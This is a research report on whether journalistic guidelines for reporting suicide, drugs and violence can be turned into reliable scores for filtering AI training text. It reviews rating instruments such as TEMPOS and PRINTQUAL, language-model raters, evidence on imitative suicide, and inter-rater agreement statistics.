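Good intentions alone do not create an exception. The Codebook mentions a magazine article that a woman wrote about her brother's suicide. An earlier press regulator accepted a complaint that the article contained too much detail, and the parties resolved the matter without a ruling. The Codebook advises that even a relative's consent does not necessarily relieve an editor of responsibility.

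WHO and IPSO both urge extra care with rare suicide methods, because a report may introduce them to people who had never heard of them. The BBFC, which gives films their age ratings in Britain, may intervene over "particularly dangerous novel information" about suicide, and separately over depictions that promote it. These two grounds closely match operational detail and endorsement. The concern with novelty also means that the risk of a detail depends partly on what the public already knows. A scorer would need some idea of how familiar a method was at the time, which is seldom clear from the page.

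Location can also count as method, although the sources disagree about how much detail to give. Samaritans advises against giving the height of a bridge or cliff. But when IPSO ruled on a complaint against Teesside Live, it found nothing excessive in a report that gave the name and height of a viaduct and mentioned that a woman had reached it through woods. IPSO's own guidance lists "the specific location" among potentially excessive details and cites the Teesside Live case without mentioning that the newspaper won.

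Ofcom applies a comparable test to crime. Under Rule 3.4, broadcasters may not describe or demonstrate criminal techniques with "essential details which could enable the commission of crime" unless they have an editorial justification. A drama can show a thief opening a safe if it leaves out the step that makes the technique work, and a rubric could draw the same distinction between a description of a technique and a usable account of it. The exception for editorial justification is less useful for a scorer, because a broadcaster might defend the exposé that reproduces a weapon manual (document F in the earlier table) on public-interest grounds, while YouTube refuses to make an exception for some of the same instructions.

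### Glamour and blame

Rule 2.4 of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code prohibits material that, in context, condones or glamorizes violent, dangerous or seriously antisocial behavior and is also likely to encourage others to copy it. The rule applies to programs taken together as well as individually. Because it requires that imitation be likely, it is narrower than most definitions of endorsement. For example, a documentary that admires a medieval warlord may glamorize violence without breaking the rule, because viewers are unlikely to copy the behavior.

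When coverage glamorizes suicide, it rarely does so by praising the act. WHO warns that honoring a dead celebrity can suggest that society honors the suicide, and advises writing about the person's life and how the death hurts others. Samaritans is wary of reports of tributes "flooding in" and of readers' comments that someone has gone to a better place. Both also warn against presenting suicide as an answer to a problem. A scorer that looks only for approval of suicide will miss the sentimental tributes that these guidelines try to discourage.

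IPSO's guidance and the Codebook differ somewhat on whether Clause 5 covers romantic treatment of suicide. The Codebook extends the clause "under the spirit of the Code" to articles that appear to romanticize suicide or suggest that a method is painless. IPSO's guidance lists romantic treatment among issues that fall outside the Code but that journalists should know about. An editor can comply with both by avoiding romantic treatment, but anyone labeling articles as compliant or not has to choose one reading.

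The guidelines also discourage too much condemnation, which the pretraining rubrics do not address. Mindframe describes harmful drug use as a public health issue and "not a moral failing". Its leaflet *Consider the language you use* prefers "person who uses drugs" to "addict" or "junkie", and favors writing about addressing drug use over writing about a "war on drugs". WHO and Samaritans reject "commit suicide" because the phrase suggests a crime, and avoid "successful" and "failed" attempts because those words make death sound like the aim.

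A rubric that simply rewards criticism of a dangerous act would therefore favor some text that health agencies consider harmful. For example, a page that calls heroin users junkies who deserve what they get is more hostile to drug use than a page that explains treatment without judgment. It would look safer on a scale from promotion to condemnation, but a person who needs help would be much better off reading the page about treatment.

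Marking pages down for individual words would be a mistake, however. The Suicide Act decriminalized suicide in 1961, but the older phrase remained common for decades. Like C4's word list, a rule against it would penalize a great deal of careful medical and historical writing. IPSO does not restrict the words journalists use because, according to the Codebook, language keeps changing.

For attacks, the advice on glamour is mostly about attention. WHO's annex on mass killings refers journalists to recommendations from Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, an American nonprofit, to give perpetrators less coverage because some people may identify with them. WHO acknowledges that imitation of attacks has been studied less than imitation of suicide. It also prefers "homicidal bombing" to "suicide bombing", arguing that the main purpose is to kill others and that the usual term adds to the stigma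 of suicidal behavior. The advice on attention is hard to apply to a document, because a long biography of a mass murderer can be neutral and contain no instructions, yet still give the murderer the attention that the recommendations try to limit.

### Cause and context

WHO warns journalists that a single factor never explains a suicide. Reporting that someone died because a relationship ended is inaccurate, and readers in the same situation may identify with the person who died. Samaritans gives the same advice about "triggers", including those that witnesses suggest at an inquest. It also advises looking at three or more years of statistics before describing a trend, because a small town can have two deaths in a month by coincidence.

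Mindframe wants journalists who report rising use of crystal methamphetamine to put it in proportion by including figures for other drugs, such as alcohol and tobacco. Older harms continue when a new drug appears, and a story about the new drug alone can exaggerate the problem. Mindframe also believes that balanced, evidence-based descriptions of drugs' bad effects can reduce use. Journalists therefore don't have to play down an alarming figure, as long as they include the comparison.

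WHO objects when journalists explain a terrorist attack by citing the attacker's suicidal thoughts. Such thoughts are common and terrorist attacks are extremely rare, so the thoughts explain very little, and the claim stigmatizes everyone who has them.

To judge whether a program is likely to incite crime, Ofcom considers its editorial purpose, the status of the people who appear and whether anyone challenges them enough. An interview in which an authoritative figure calls for violence unchallenged is more likely to break Rule 3.1 than one with a skeptical interviewer. YouTube also considers whether opposing views are included, but Ofcom adds the speaker's standing, which matters because the same sentence may be more dangerous from a respected preacher than from an anonymous caller.

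Ofcom's advice to challenge claims conflicts a little with WHO's advice, because a writer usually has to repeat a claim to challenge it. WHO prefers that journalists lead with the facts and avoid repeating myths about suicide whenever possible, because readers of "myths versus facts" articles tend to remember the myths. A page that lists ten false beliefs about suicide and corrects each one meets Ofcom's standard but goes against WHO's advice. This suggests that a rebuttal should put the correction first, though it doesn't make rebuttals dangerous.

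### Sources and accuracy

The guidelines advise journalists on choosing sources, based partly on what each source is likely to get wrong. WHO recommends official statistics, prevention experts and people who have lived through a suicidal crisis. It urges caution with newly bereaved relatives, whose grief and hindsight can distort what they remember. Samaritans warns that police officers and paramedics often give graphic evidence at inquests without knowing that publishing it could put others at risk. For reporting on drugs, Mindframe suggests researchers, clinicians and people with experience of drug use.

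WHO and Samaritans advise against publishing the contents of a suicide note, even when it is authentic and relevant, because it can romanticize the death and lead a vulnerable reader to identify with the writer. WHO's advice applies even if the note is already public, since a newspaper reaches a different audience from the people who first saw it.

IPSO also enforces accuracy. In one of its examples, two newspapers reporting on the inquest into a 13-year-old's death quoted the coroner as saying that the child had a "previously well-known mental health history". A recording showed that the coroner had said there was "no known mental health history". The reporter had misheard. Nothing in the printed sentence would have made a reader suspicious, and a scorer would probably have counted the coroner's name and the quotation marks in the article's favor.

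Newspapers may report claims that turn out to be false if they present them as claims. A reader complained that The Sun had linked an online "monster" to child suicides, although the story was a hoax. IPSO found no breach because the paper had attributed the link to the police and other publications. Readers can still come away believing an attributed claim, a weakness this ruling shares with the Microsoft taxonomy's treatment of attributed health claims. IPSO tells journalists to consider a source's credibility before deciding to publish, but readers cannot see from the published page whether they did.

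### Pointers to help

WHO wants every report on suicide to say where readers can find help, preferably at the start. It suggests listing only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people, and checking regularly that the contact details still work. Samaritans gives similar advice. IPSO says only that editors "may find it helpful" to include such details. WHO and Samaritans also encourage stories about people who came through a crisis.

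Samaritans points out that even an account of surviving a suicide attempt and recovering may encourage imitation if it mentions the method or place. Clause 5 does not let a newspaper offset excessive detail with a helpline number, and a scorer could sensibly copy this rule.

A program can easily detect a helpline number, but a missing one is weak evidence that a page is irresponsible. Text extraction may have removed the number, or it may be in a different chunk of the page. Many pages, such as a statistical table of causes of death, also have no reason to include one.

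### Dose, completeness and the hour of broadcast

Harm reduction tries to make dangerous behavior less dangerous without requiring people to stop, and it needs the kind of detail that suicide guidelines tell writers to leave out. The leaflet in the earlier table (document B) is useful only if it explains technique. Advice to avoid a dangerous amount of a drug has to state the amount, but a reader who wants to die can use the same information. In the Northampton ruling, the lethal dose was among the facts that made the article a breach.

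The difference is mainly in the reader and the purpose. Someone who picks up a safer-injecting leaflet has most likely already decided to inject, so the information changes how they do it more than whether they do. A newspaper's readers include people in crisis who were not looking for a method. But anyone can find the leaflet once it is on the web, so the reasoning behind the suicide rules applies to it at least weakly. Mindframe's advice doesn't settle the matter, because it covers communication about people who use drugs, whereas the leaflet is written for them.

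A rubric could reduce the conflict by scoring details according to what they help a reader do. It would distinguish instructions for avoiding infection, which help a reader stay alive, from instructions for concealing a fatal dose. But some facts, such as doses, can be used either to stay safe or to cause harm, so a rule about purpose cannot fully resolve the conflict.

Encyclopedias conflict with the advice to journalists because they are supposed to cover their subjects completely, including facts that few readers need. A newspaper editor can leave out a fact if the story makes sense without it. The press and broadcasting rules above also do not govern encyclopedias. An article on a famous bridge will normally give its height and may describe deaths there, which Samaritans advises journalists not to do. An article on a medicine may discuss toxic doses. The recommendation to give mass killers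 less attention is also hard to reconcile with having an article about one.

Some of the journalists' rules also work for reference works. An encyclopedia article loses little by not calling a death painless, not reducing a suicide to one cause and leaving out the text of a note, because these rules regulate manner and accuracy. The rules about method and place, however, require it to omit true and relevant facts. It would be unreasonable for a scorer to mark down every encyclopedia article that includes such facts, or to exempt any page because it reads like an encyclopedia.

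Broadcasters, unlike publishers of leaflets or encyclopedias, can hold material until later in the evening. British television should generally not show material unsuitable for children between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., when the "watershed" begins. Ofcom applies this rule to drugs in stages.

- Programs made primarily for children may not feature illegal drug use without a strong editorial justification.
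- Before the watershed, other programs should generally avoid it, and may not condone, encourage or glamorize it without an editorial justification.
- Programs that many people under 18 are likely to see may not condone, encourage or glamorize it either, whatever the hour, without such a justification.

The same rules cover smoking and the misuse of alcohol. Violence that children could easily imitate also needs a justification before 9 p.m., and a strong one in a children's program. A fight scene that breaks the code at 4 p.m. can comply unedited at 10 p.m.

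Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, would cover the BBC's websites, apps and social media accounts. Online material has no set broadcast time, so the draft has no watershed and would instead require the BBC to take measures such as content warnings, parental controls or age checks. Its rules on glamorizing dangerous behavior and on suicide methods are nearly identical to those for television. The draft is the closest of these documents to a rulebook for web pages, but it relies on safeguards around the page as much as on rules about the wording.

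### What an editor knows that a scorer does not

Ofcom's rules repeatedly make exceptions for material that is "justified by the context". For broadcasts, context includes the editorial content, the channel, the time, the programs before and after, the likely audience and its expectations, and the effect on people who come across the material unawares. A transcript fully captures only the editorial content. The 2026 draft replaces the scheduling factors with ones suited to the web, including how people encounter the content, how old it is, how long it stays available and who can access it. Most of these are also missing from a page's plain text.

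Much of the guidance on reporting suicide concerns placement. WHO prefers stories to run on an inside page rather than the front page, and later in a news bulletin rather than first. Samaritans agrees, but HoldtheFrontPage's *‘Don’t splash on suicides’, mental health charity urges editors* reports that the regulator, IPSO, circulated the charity's 2020 guidelines to newspapers while letting them decide how prominently to run stories. In a training corpus, an article's text is the same whether it ran on the front page or an inside page.

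WHO also warns against repetition, because a report that is harmless once may cause harm if it runs daily for a week. A scorer that reads one document at a time cannot detect this. A developer could count near-identical reports across the corpus, but the count would describe the collection and would not justify lowering any single document's score.

Pictures and links can breach the advice even when an article's text follows it. WHO discourages photographs of the scene of a suicide, and the *Reporting of substance media toolkit* (Scottish Families Affected by Alcohol and Drugs and Adfam, 2022) treats images of people who are drunk or unconscious as stigmatizing. Samaritans tells journalists not to link to forums that glorify suicide. Text extraction discards photographs and may discard link addresses, so the scorer would miss any breach they contain.

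The public-interest reason for including a disturbing detail is even harder to infer from the text. The editor may know that a coroner relied on it, that a public authority ignored a hazard or that a false rumor is spreading. IPSO expects journalists to be able to explain such decisions, and offers advice around the clock before publication. If someone complains, its committee hears the newspaper's reasons. A scorer has access only to the reasons stated in the article.

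Developers could restore some of this information by giving the scorer each text's web address, which often identifies a newspaper, a hospital or a forum, and its date, which helps establish whether a method was new. But an editor's judgment about audience depends on controlling who is likely to see the work, and training removes that control. A model trained on a leaflet for people who inject drugs and a textbook for toxicologists may draw on either when answering a 14-year-old.

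## Can those editorial rules be turned into reliable scores?

Suicide reporting is the best test case because researchers have scored news stories against its guidelines for years and published how often the raters agreed. Such scoring is still common. RTHK (2026) reports that the University of Hong Kong's suicide research center issued new recommendations in September after studying 1,200 online news stories.

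### How TEMPOS works

The simplest instruments are checklists, such as the scorecard for Indian newspapers in *Application of a Scorecard Tool for Assessing and Engaging Media*, on which a rater marks ten good features and ten bad ones as present or absent. A checklist is quick to use, but it gives a passing mention of a suicide method the same score as a graphic account of it. *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* (Sorensen, Lien et al., 2022) describes a scale that separates the two and is still short enough for a newsroom.

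The team turned the American reporting recommendations into ten criteria. Each criterion has three levels (2 for full adherence, 1 for partial, 0 for none), each with its own written definition. Four raters tried the scale on five articles, and the team rewrote the definitions that had confused the raters. After five outside experts on suicide contagion commented on the draft, the team revised it again and tested it on ten articles.

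The main test used 220 American articles from June 2018, when the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain died by suicide three days apart. Sorensen and one of five other raters independently rated each article. The table shows how often the two ratings matched exactly, along with kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

| TEMPOS criterion | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
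| Details about the suicide note | 97% | 0.98 |
| Details about the method or scene | 92% | 0.94 |
| Visual content | 92% | 0.83 |
| Prevention and mental health resources | 81% | 0.74 |
| Appropriate, non-stigmatizing language | 83% | 0.59 |
| Reasons and risk factors | 77% | 0.57 |
| Framing of suicide | 74% | 0.51 |
| Factual, non-speculative information | 68% | 0.45 |
| Sensational language | 73% | 0.38 |
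| Glamorization of suicide | 76% | 0.17 |
| Average | 81% | 0.62 |

For the top four criteria, raters mostly check whether something is on the page: the contents of a note, an account of the method, a picture, or a source of help. For stigmatizing language, they can partly rely on known phrases such as "commit suicide". To judge reasons and factual accuracy, they must decide whether the writer oversimplified or speculated, which probably depends on how much they think the writer knew. Framing, sensationalism and glamorization concern the impression the whole article makes. Agreement on these was among the weakest, but they are the criteria closest to what a framing score is supposed to measure.

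The kappa of 0.17 for glamorization is partly a statistical effect. Very few articles glamorized suicide, and the average score was 1.79 out of 2. When nearly every article deserves the same rating, raters often agree by chance, and kappa subtracts that agreement. If two raters each gave full marks to a random 90 percent of articles, they would agree on 82 percent of them. That rarity should also have raised exact agreement, but it was only 76 percent, below the average for the scale, so the raters did disagree about what counts as glamorization.

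The kappa for method is slightly higher than is possible with 92 percent exact agreement on a three-point scale with linear weights. The two columns may cover different sets of articles, since raters could mark some criteria "not applicable". The ranking of the criteria is probably still sound.

### PRINTQUAL and the problem of totals

PRINTQUAL is a British checklist for newspapers with 19 items for poor reporting and four for good reporting. *PRINTQUAL* (2014), which introduced the checklist, reports a kappa of at least 0.75 for all but three items, and at least 0.60 for those three. *Newspaper reporting on a cluster of suicides in the UK* (John, Hawton and colleagues, 2017) lists the three, based on a test with 30 articles: recommended or discouraged phrases, identification of suicide "hotspots", and explicit detail of the method.

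Method detail is therefore among the most reliably scored items in TEMPOS and among the least reliably scored in PRINTQUAL. One likely reason is that in PRINTQUAL, John and colleagues define explicit detail as anything more than stating the method, so raters have to decide where stating ends. In TEMPOS, raters can give borderline cases the middle score. IPSO had to draw a similar line between the Northampton and Gloucestershire reports.

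John and colleagues applied PRINTQUAL to 577 newspaper articles about a cluster of suicides among young people around Bridgend, in South Wales. Only four articles had no poor-quality items, and 13 percent told readers where to find information or advice. Regional newspapers had fewer faults than national ones, and the tabloids had the most.

Adding up the items causes problems in both instruments. A TEMPOS total is the points an article earned divided by the points available. An article that describes the method in full but gets full marks on everything else earns 18 of 20 points, or 90 percent. So does an article whose only fault is stigmatizing language. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a full description of the method may be more likely to prompt imitation than stigmatizing language, and suggest weighting the criteria.

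Jarvis, Alves and colleagues (2025) turned editorial rules into a scoring tool for online reporting in *Development of the PRINTQUAL-Web Tool for Assessing the Quality of Online News*. They drew up 22 items from 342 articles about the death of a British television celebrity, and experts ranked the items to produce weights. The weights let some faults count for more than others, but they are based on expert judgment, not measured effects on suicides.

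### Language models as raters

In *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (2025), Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 and Claude Opus 40 Hebrew newspaper articles and a 15-item questionnaire based on the WHO guidelines. Two psychology students rated the same articles. The analysis left out the items on front-page placement and images. The prompt gives an article one point for each fault, so a higher total is worse.

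The researchers compared total scores using the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.92 between the two students but only 0.68 between the two models. ChatGPT-4's correlation was 0.81 with one student and 0.87 with the other, while Claude's were 0.73 and 0.78.

The four raters disagreed mainly about prominence and causes. Claude gave the lowest scores on both, while ChatGPT-4 gave the highest scores on simplistic explanations of the cause. The raters did not differ significantly on whether an article included prevention information. The paper's abstract says Claude estimated lower compliance with the guidelines, but under the prompt's scoring, lower scores meant fewer faults, so Claude was the more lenient model.

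*The role of generative artificial intelligence in evaluating adherence* (Elyoseph, Nobile and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to score 120 articles, 40 each in English, Hebrew and French. GPT-4o's total scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the average of two human raters, and Claude's had 0.72. The human raters' scores also had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Agreement was lowest for the English articles, possibly because their raters were not native speakers.

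The average scores, 7.00 for the human raters and 7.12 for the models, make the agreement look closer than it was. On individual articles, the gap between human and model scores had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, while the human scores themselves had a standard deviation of only 1.46. Much of the close match in the averages came from errors in opposite directions canceling out.

Two raters can also give an article the same total while disagreeing on individual items. With 13 items, they could each find six faults with none in common. Elyoseph and colleagues print the separate ratings for one Hebrew article, and the raters disagree on several items. Both models found a mention of suicide in the headline and neither human did, although this should be one of the easiest items to check. Claude missed a single-cause explanation that the other three raters found. One human saw no prevention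 information, but the others all did.

Some items measure an article's topic rather than its treatment. The questionnaire gives an article a point if it describes the dead person as a celebrity, and another if it insinuates a connection between suicide and a social role, such as soldier or student. An accurate report of a famous actor's death gets the first point however carefully the journalist writes it. That may be acceptable for monitoring newspapers, since celebrity deaths carry the clearest risk of imitation, but it would be a mistake in a score meant to separate framing from topic.

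*A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage* (Levi-Belz and Elyoseph, 2026) describes a system that also corrects articles automatically. Its ratings correlated at 0.77 with human ratings, again on 120 articles in the three languages. After the system revised the articles, average adherence rose from about 45 to about 85 percent, and new human raters confirmed the improvement. A language model can apparently revise articles to meet these items as well as check for them, though the study did not test whether the revised articles were safer to read.

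The named models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably apply the items more consistently. But even a better model can't reliably score an item that trained people disagree on, because there is no agreed answer to match.

Scoring a whole corpus usually requires a smaller trained model. Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds in *A machine learning approach to detect potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content*. They hand-labeled 2,519 radio and television transcripts from Oregon and Washington, then trained a word-frequency classifier and Google's BERT to reproduce the labels. The best F1 scores ranged from about 0.90 for recognizing a celebrity suicide to 0.58 for choosing a transcript's main focus from 14 categories.

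Those scores average how well the classifiers recognized that a feature was absent and how well they recognized that it was present. They usually scored above 0.90 on absence, but only 0.4 to 0.6 on presence for most features. Most features appeared in 6 to 14 percent of transcripts, so the classifiers had few examples of them to learn from. The number of examples mattered more than how subtle the feature seemed. For instance, the item on myths about suicide excludes transcripts that mention a myth and debunk it, yet the word-frequency classifier reached an F1 of 0.75 on it, about the same as on several simpler items.

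Metzler and colleagues suspect that celebrity suicides were easy to classify because the classifiers could learn the names of the celebrities who had died that year. This shortcut would fail on a training corpus that covers decades.

### Do the scored items track harm?

Raters can agree perfectly on whether a text has a feature even if that feature harms no one. The main evidence that suicide reporting does harm is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), a meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues in the BMJ, a medical journal. They looked for the "Werther effect", the rise in suicides after publicity about a suicide. Their main analyses used 20 studies that compared suicides before and after news coverage.

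After reports of a celebrity's suicide, total suicides rose by 13 percent (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 18 percent) over a typical follow-up of four weeks. When the reports gave the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30 percent (18 to 44 percent). If the rise in total suicides is real, the reports led to additional deaths and did not only change the method used by people who would have died anyway.

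For suicide reporting in general, the rate ratio was 1.002 for each additional article, with an interval of 0.997 to 1.008. Even an effect this small could add up over many articles. If the ratio applied repeatedly, 50 additional articles would mean about 10 percent more suicides, though the data are also consistent with a decrease. The estimate comes from five studies, which mostly followed deaths for a day or so and counted every kind of article together, so stories that discourage suicide could have hidden the effect of stories that encourage it.

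None of the pooled studies graded the coverage against the guidelines. The 30 percent figure compares deaths before and after the reports, so it does not measure how many deaths would have followed if the same newspapers had left the method out. The figure makes method detail a plausible cause of harm, especially since the increase was larger for the reported method than for suicides overall, but a scorer cannot treat it as the measured effect of losing two points on a TEMPOS criterion.

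The studies were also observational, so other events in the same weeks may have affected the suicide rate. Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Small or null findings about celebrities may have gone unpublished, in which case the 13 percent is too high. Three of the 14 celebrity studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and when the researchers dropped two of those three, the increase fell to 10 percent.

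Single-country estimates differ widely too. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, found a 16.4 percent increase in suicides in South Korea within a day of the reports. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, cites a 4.7 percent increase after 109 celebrity suicides in Japan. The review also concludes that imitation mainly follows the deaths of entertainers and political figures, and does not follow those of famous villains or the very rich. Who died, which editing cannot change, may therefore matter as much as how the journalist wrote about the death.

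It is hard to tell from a single place like Bridgend whether coverage causes deaths, because deaths also cause coverage. Nine more deaths accompanied a surge of coverage that began in late January 2008. Only three followed a second, larger surge in February. By then, however, health services and charities were offering support in the area, and an international press conference had warned journalists about their role. John and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of articles and deaths soon afterwards.

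Sorensen and colleagues cite more direct evidence that changing coverage helps. In the 1980s, suicide prevention experts in Vienna persuaded the press to follow guidelines for reporting railway suicides, and suicides (presumably those on the railway) fell by 84 percent. The fall is too large to dismiss, but the newspapers also published fewer stories, so we cannot separate the effect of better reporting from the effect of less reporting.

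The evidence for individual items is uneven. Metzler and colleagues note that many recommendations rest on expert consensus. They mention one study that linked articles repeating myths about suicide to later increases in suicide, but they found no conclusive evidence on single-cause explanations. Most of these instruments include an item meant to capture such explanations in some form.

### Stories of recovery

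There is some better evidence for the protective items, because researchers can safely ask people to read a hopeful story. Researchers call the benefit of such stories the "Papageno effect", after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of another way out. Metzler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomized trials in which stories about people who coped with suicidal thoughts slightly reduced such thoughts in their audience. According to *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality*, vulnerable people benefited most, and recovery stories had clearer benefits than other prevention messages.

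Random assignment removes most doubts about cause, but the trials measure something narrower than deaths. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) had 172 patients read either an article about someone who had mastered a crisis or an unrelated article, and answer questionnaires for a week. *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) followed 299 teenagers for four weeks after they watched a video about recovery or one unrelated to mental health. This design can show whether a recovery story is better than no story about suicide, but not whether adding a hopeful paragraph to an ordinary news report makes the report safer.

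TEMPOS has a criterion for prevention resources but no separate one for recovery stories, although raters may count them under framing. The classifier study labeled recovery stories separately and reached an F1 of about 0.75.

### Drugs and violence

These figures apply only to suicide. Researchers have studied imitation of attacks less, and the advice on drugs and broadcasting includes no comparable estimate of how many people copy what they read or watch. Suicide is unusually easy to study this way because death records give a date and method for most cases, whereas nobody keeps a daily national count of people who try a drug for the first time after reading about it. A developer could still write similar items for the other subjects, but would have to rely more on editors' judgment about which items matter.

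### From news stories to a training corpus

The most useful thing to copy is the separate item. Instead of asking a model how responsibly a page treats suicide, a developer could ask several narrow questions and store each answer:

- Does the page name a method, and does it add details such as a dose or a way to obtain the means?
- Does it reveal what a suicide note said?
- Does it present one event as the whole cause?
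- Does it say where to find help?
- Does it tell the story of someone who came through a crisis?

Raters agree well on questions about the suicide note and sources of help, and they can agree well on method if it is clearly defined. A question about glamour may still be worth asking, but a single rater's answer to it deserves less trust. If each question is scored separately, the developer could rewrite every page that gives a dose and ignore the absence of a helpline, which a total score would not allow. The question about method also adapts easily to drugs or weapons, where it becomes a test for operational detail, though the high kappas from suicide news may not hold there.

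Even for suicide, the instruments work better on news than on other web text. Sorensen and colleagues found TEMPOS easy to use on reports of individual deaths but harder to use on articles about suicide trends or suicide in general. A corpus also contains novels, forum posts, medical papers and song lyrics, and the instruments' definitions may make little sense for these.

The evidence of harm carries over much less well, because all of it concerns human readers. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that coverage leads to suicides in three ways: readers identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as an acceptable response to difficulties, or learn of a method. All three require a reader who is already at risk, which a language model in training is not. The studies also measured deaths in the days and weeks after a burst of coverage, while a training corpus mixes articles from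 many years.

A document could still contribute to harm later if a model trained on it gives a method to someone in crisis or describes a death as peaceful. Developers can use the research on human readers to help judge the model's answer, but not to estimate how much more likely one article in the corpus made that answer. The difference between reading and training also matters for the protective items. A helpline number beside a news story can help a reader that day, but a model that learned the number in training might repeat it years after the line closed.

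## Do human raters agree on framing once they agree on the topic?

Raters of stories about suicide agreed closely on whether a story revealed the contents of a note, but much less on whether it glamorized the death. The same could be true of texts on drugs, weapons and extremism. If raters agree that a page is about heroin but not on whether it promotes heroin, a scorer trained on their labels has no consistent standard to learn, and nobody can say how accurate it is.

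Researchers have published many figures for how well raters agree on harmful text, but most combine topic with framing or measure agreement on something else, usually severity. The few that come close to measuring agreement on framing within a fixed topic are low to moderate. Detailed guidelines can probably raise agreement a good deal.

### Kappa and alpha

Two raters who label pages at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

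kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pages that both raters labeled the same way. Chance agreement is the share that would match if each rater used every label as often as before but assigned the labels to pages at random. Fleiss' kappa likewise corrects for chance agreement, but with three or more raters. By a common convention, kappa values from 0.4 to 0.6 are "moderate" and values from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial", though whether 0.6 is good enough depends on what the labels are for.

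Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count small disagreements on an ordered scale less than large ones. For two raters and unordered labels, it is usually very close to kappa.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a label is rare, as glamorization was in the suicide stories. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled tweets in eight languages and marked scams in part of the sample. They agreed on more than 97 percent of tweets, but kappa for scams averaged only 0.25.

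### A worked example

Suppose two raters label 100 invented pages with the Microsoft taxonomy, in which Topical pages discuss a harm and Toxic pages promote it or help with it.

| | B: Safe | B: Topical | B: Toxic | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Safe | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A: Topical | 0 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| A: Toxic | 0 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Total for B | 50 | 27 | 23 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of the 100 pages. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.27 + 0.22 × 0.23, or about 0.376. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.376) ÷ (1 − 0.376), or about 0.76, which most papers would report as substantial agreement.

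The raters always agreed on whether a page touches on a harm, so all 15 of their disagreements were about framing. They agreed on the framing of 35 of the 50 pages that do touch on a harm, or 70 percent. Each rater used the two remaining labels almost equally often, so chance would produce about 50.5 percent agreement on these pages, and kappa falls to about 0.39. Alpha falls from 0.76 to 0.40.

Adding easy pages widens the gap between overall agreement and agreement on the difficult pages. If the raters also agree on 900 more Safe pages, which brings the sample closer to the mix in a real corpus, raw agreement rises to 98.5 percent and kappa to 0.84. The raters are no better at judging framing, and kappa on the 50 difficult pages is still 0.39.

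An overall figure can also make agreement on framing look worse than it is. If the 15 disagreements had been between Safe and Topical, overall kappa would have been about 0.74, even though the raters never disagreed about whether a page was promotion or discussion. So a kappa of about 0.75 is consistent with either poor or perfect agreement on framing. Researchers have to calculate agreement separately on the pages that both raters place within the topic to tell which it is.

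Comparing totals is even less informative. In the example, the two raters' counts of Topical and Toxic pages differ by only one page each. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes a real case in which two annotators labeled the same 400 items from a dataset for training chatbots. One called 162 of them harmful and the other 170, and their counts of unhelpful items were 184 and 183. Kappa was only 0.50, so they often chose different items.

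### The Microsoft benchmark

The most relevant labels come from TTP-Eval, the benchmark Mendu and colleagues built to test their scorers. They used GPT-4 Omni to narrow a million random web pages to about 50,000 that might involve a harm, then sampled 491 pages across topics. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years of experience with such content, labeled every page independently and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77.

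Agreement of 0.77 is good for whole web pages, but it measures topic and framing together. The benchmark has 211 Topical labels and 167 Toxic ones, and a page can carry labels for several harms, so at least 113 of the 491 pages have no harm label. Agreement on those pages counts toward the 0.77. Mendu and colleagues give no separate figure for distinguishing Topical from Toxic.

In the worked example, the overall alpha was 0.76 but the alpha on framing was 0.40, so the benchmark's 0.77 does not rule out low agreement on framing. It isn't evidence of low agreement on framing either, because the experts may have disagreed mainly about whether a page touched on a harm at all. Anyone with their original, separate labels could settle the question in a few minutes.

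The sample is also too small for some subjects. Only 12 pages are Toxic for self-inflicted harm, compared with 41 for sexual content, much of which is easy to recognize. If the experts had disagreed about three of the 12, a quarter of that group, the overall alpha would barely have changed, because three pages are only 0.6 percent of the benchmark.

### Severity

Severity ratings look a lot like framing ratings, because both measure how bad a text is. In *Sex, drugs, and violence*, Raimondo and Rudzicz (2016) collected severity ratings for more than 1,000 excerpts from Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction. Three crowdworkers rated each excerpt for sex, substance abuse and violence, on a four-point scale from nothing inappropriate to explicit or disturbing content. Fleiss' kappa was 0.13 for sex, 0.01 for substance abuse and 0.17 for violence.

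The figure for drugs is indistinguishable from chance. Fleiss' kappa can understate agreement on a four-point scale because it treats neighboring ratings as complete disagreement, but the correlation between raters was also below 0.12. The scale works like a film rating, so a story that glorifies cocaine and a story about a life it ruined could both be "Mature", and the ratings don't show whether the crowdworkers could tell the two apart. The study does show that untrained readers can fail to agree on how strong the content is, which would be a poor starting point for judging how a writer treats it.

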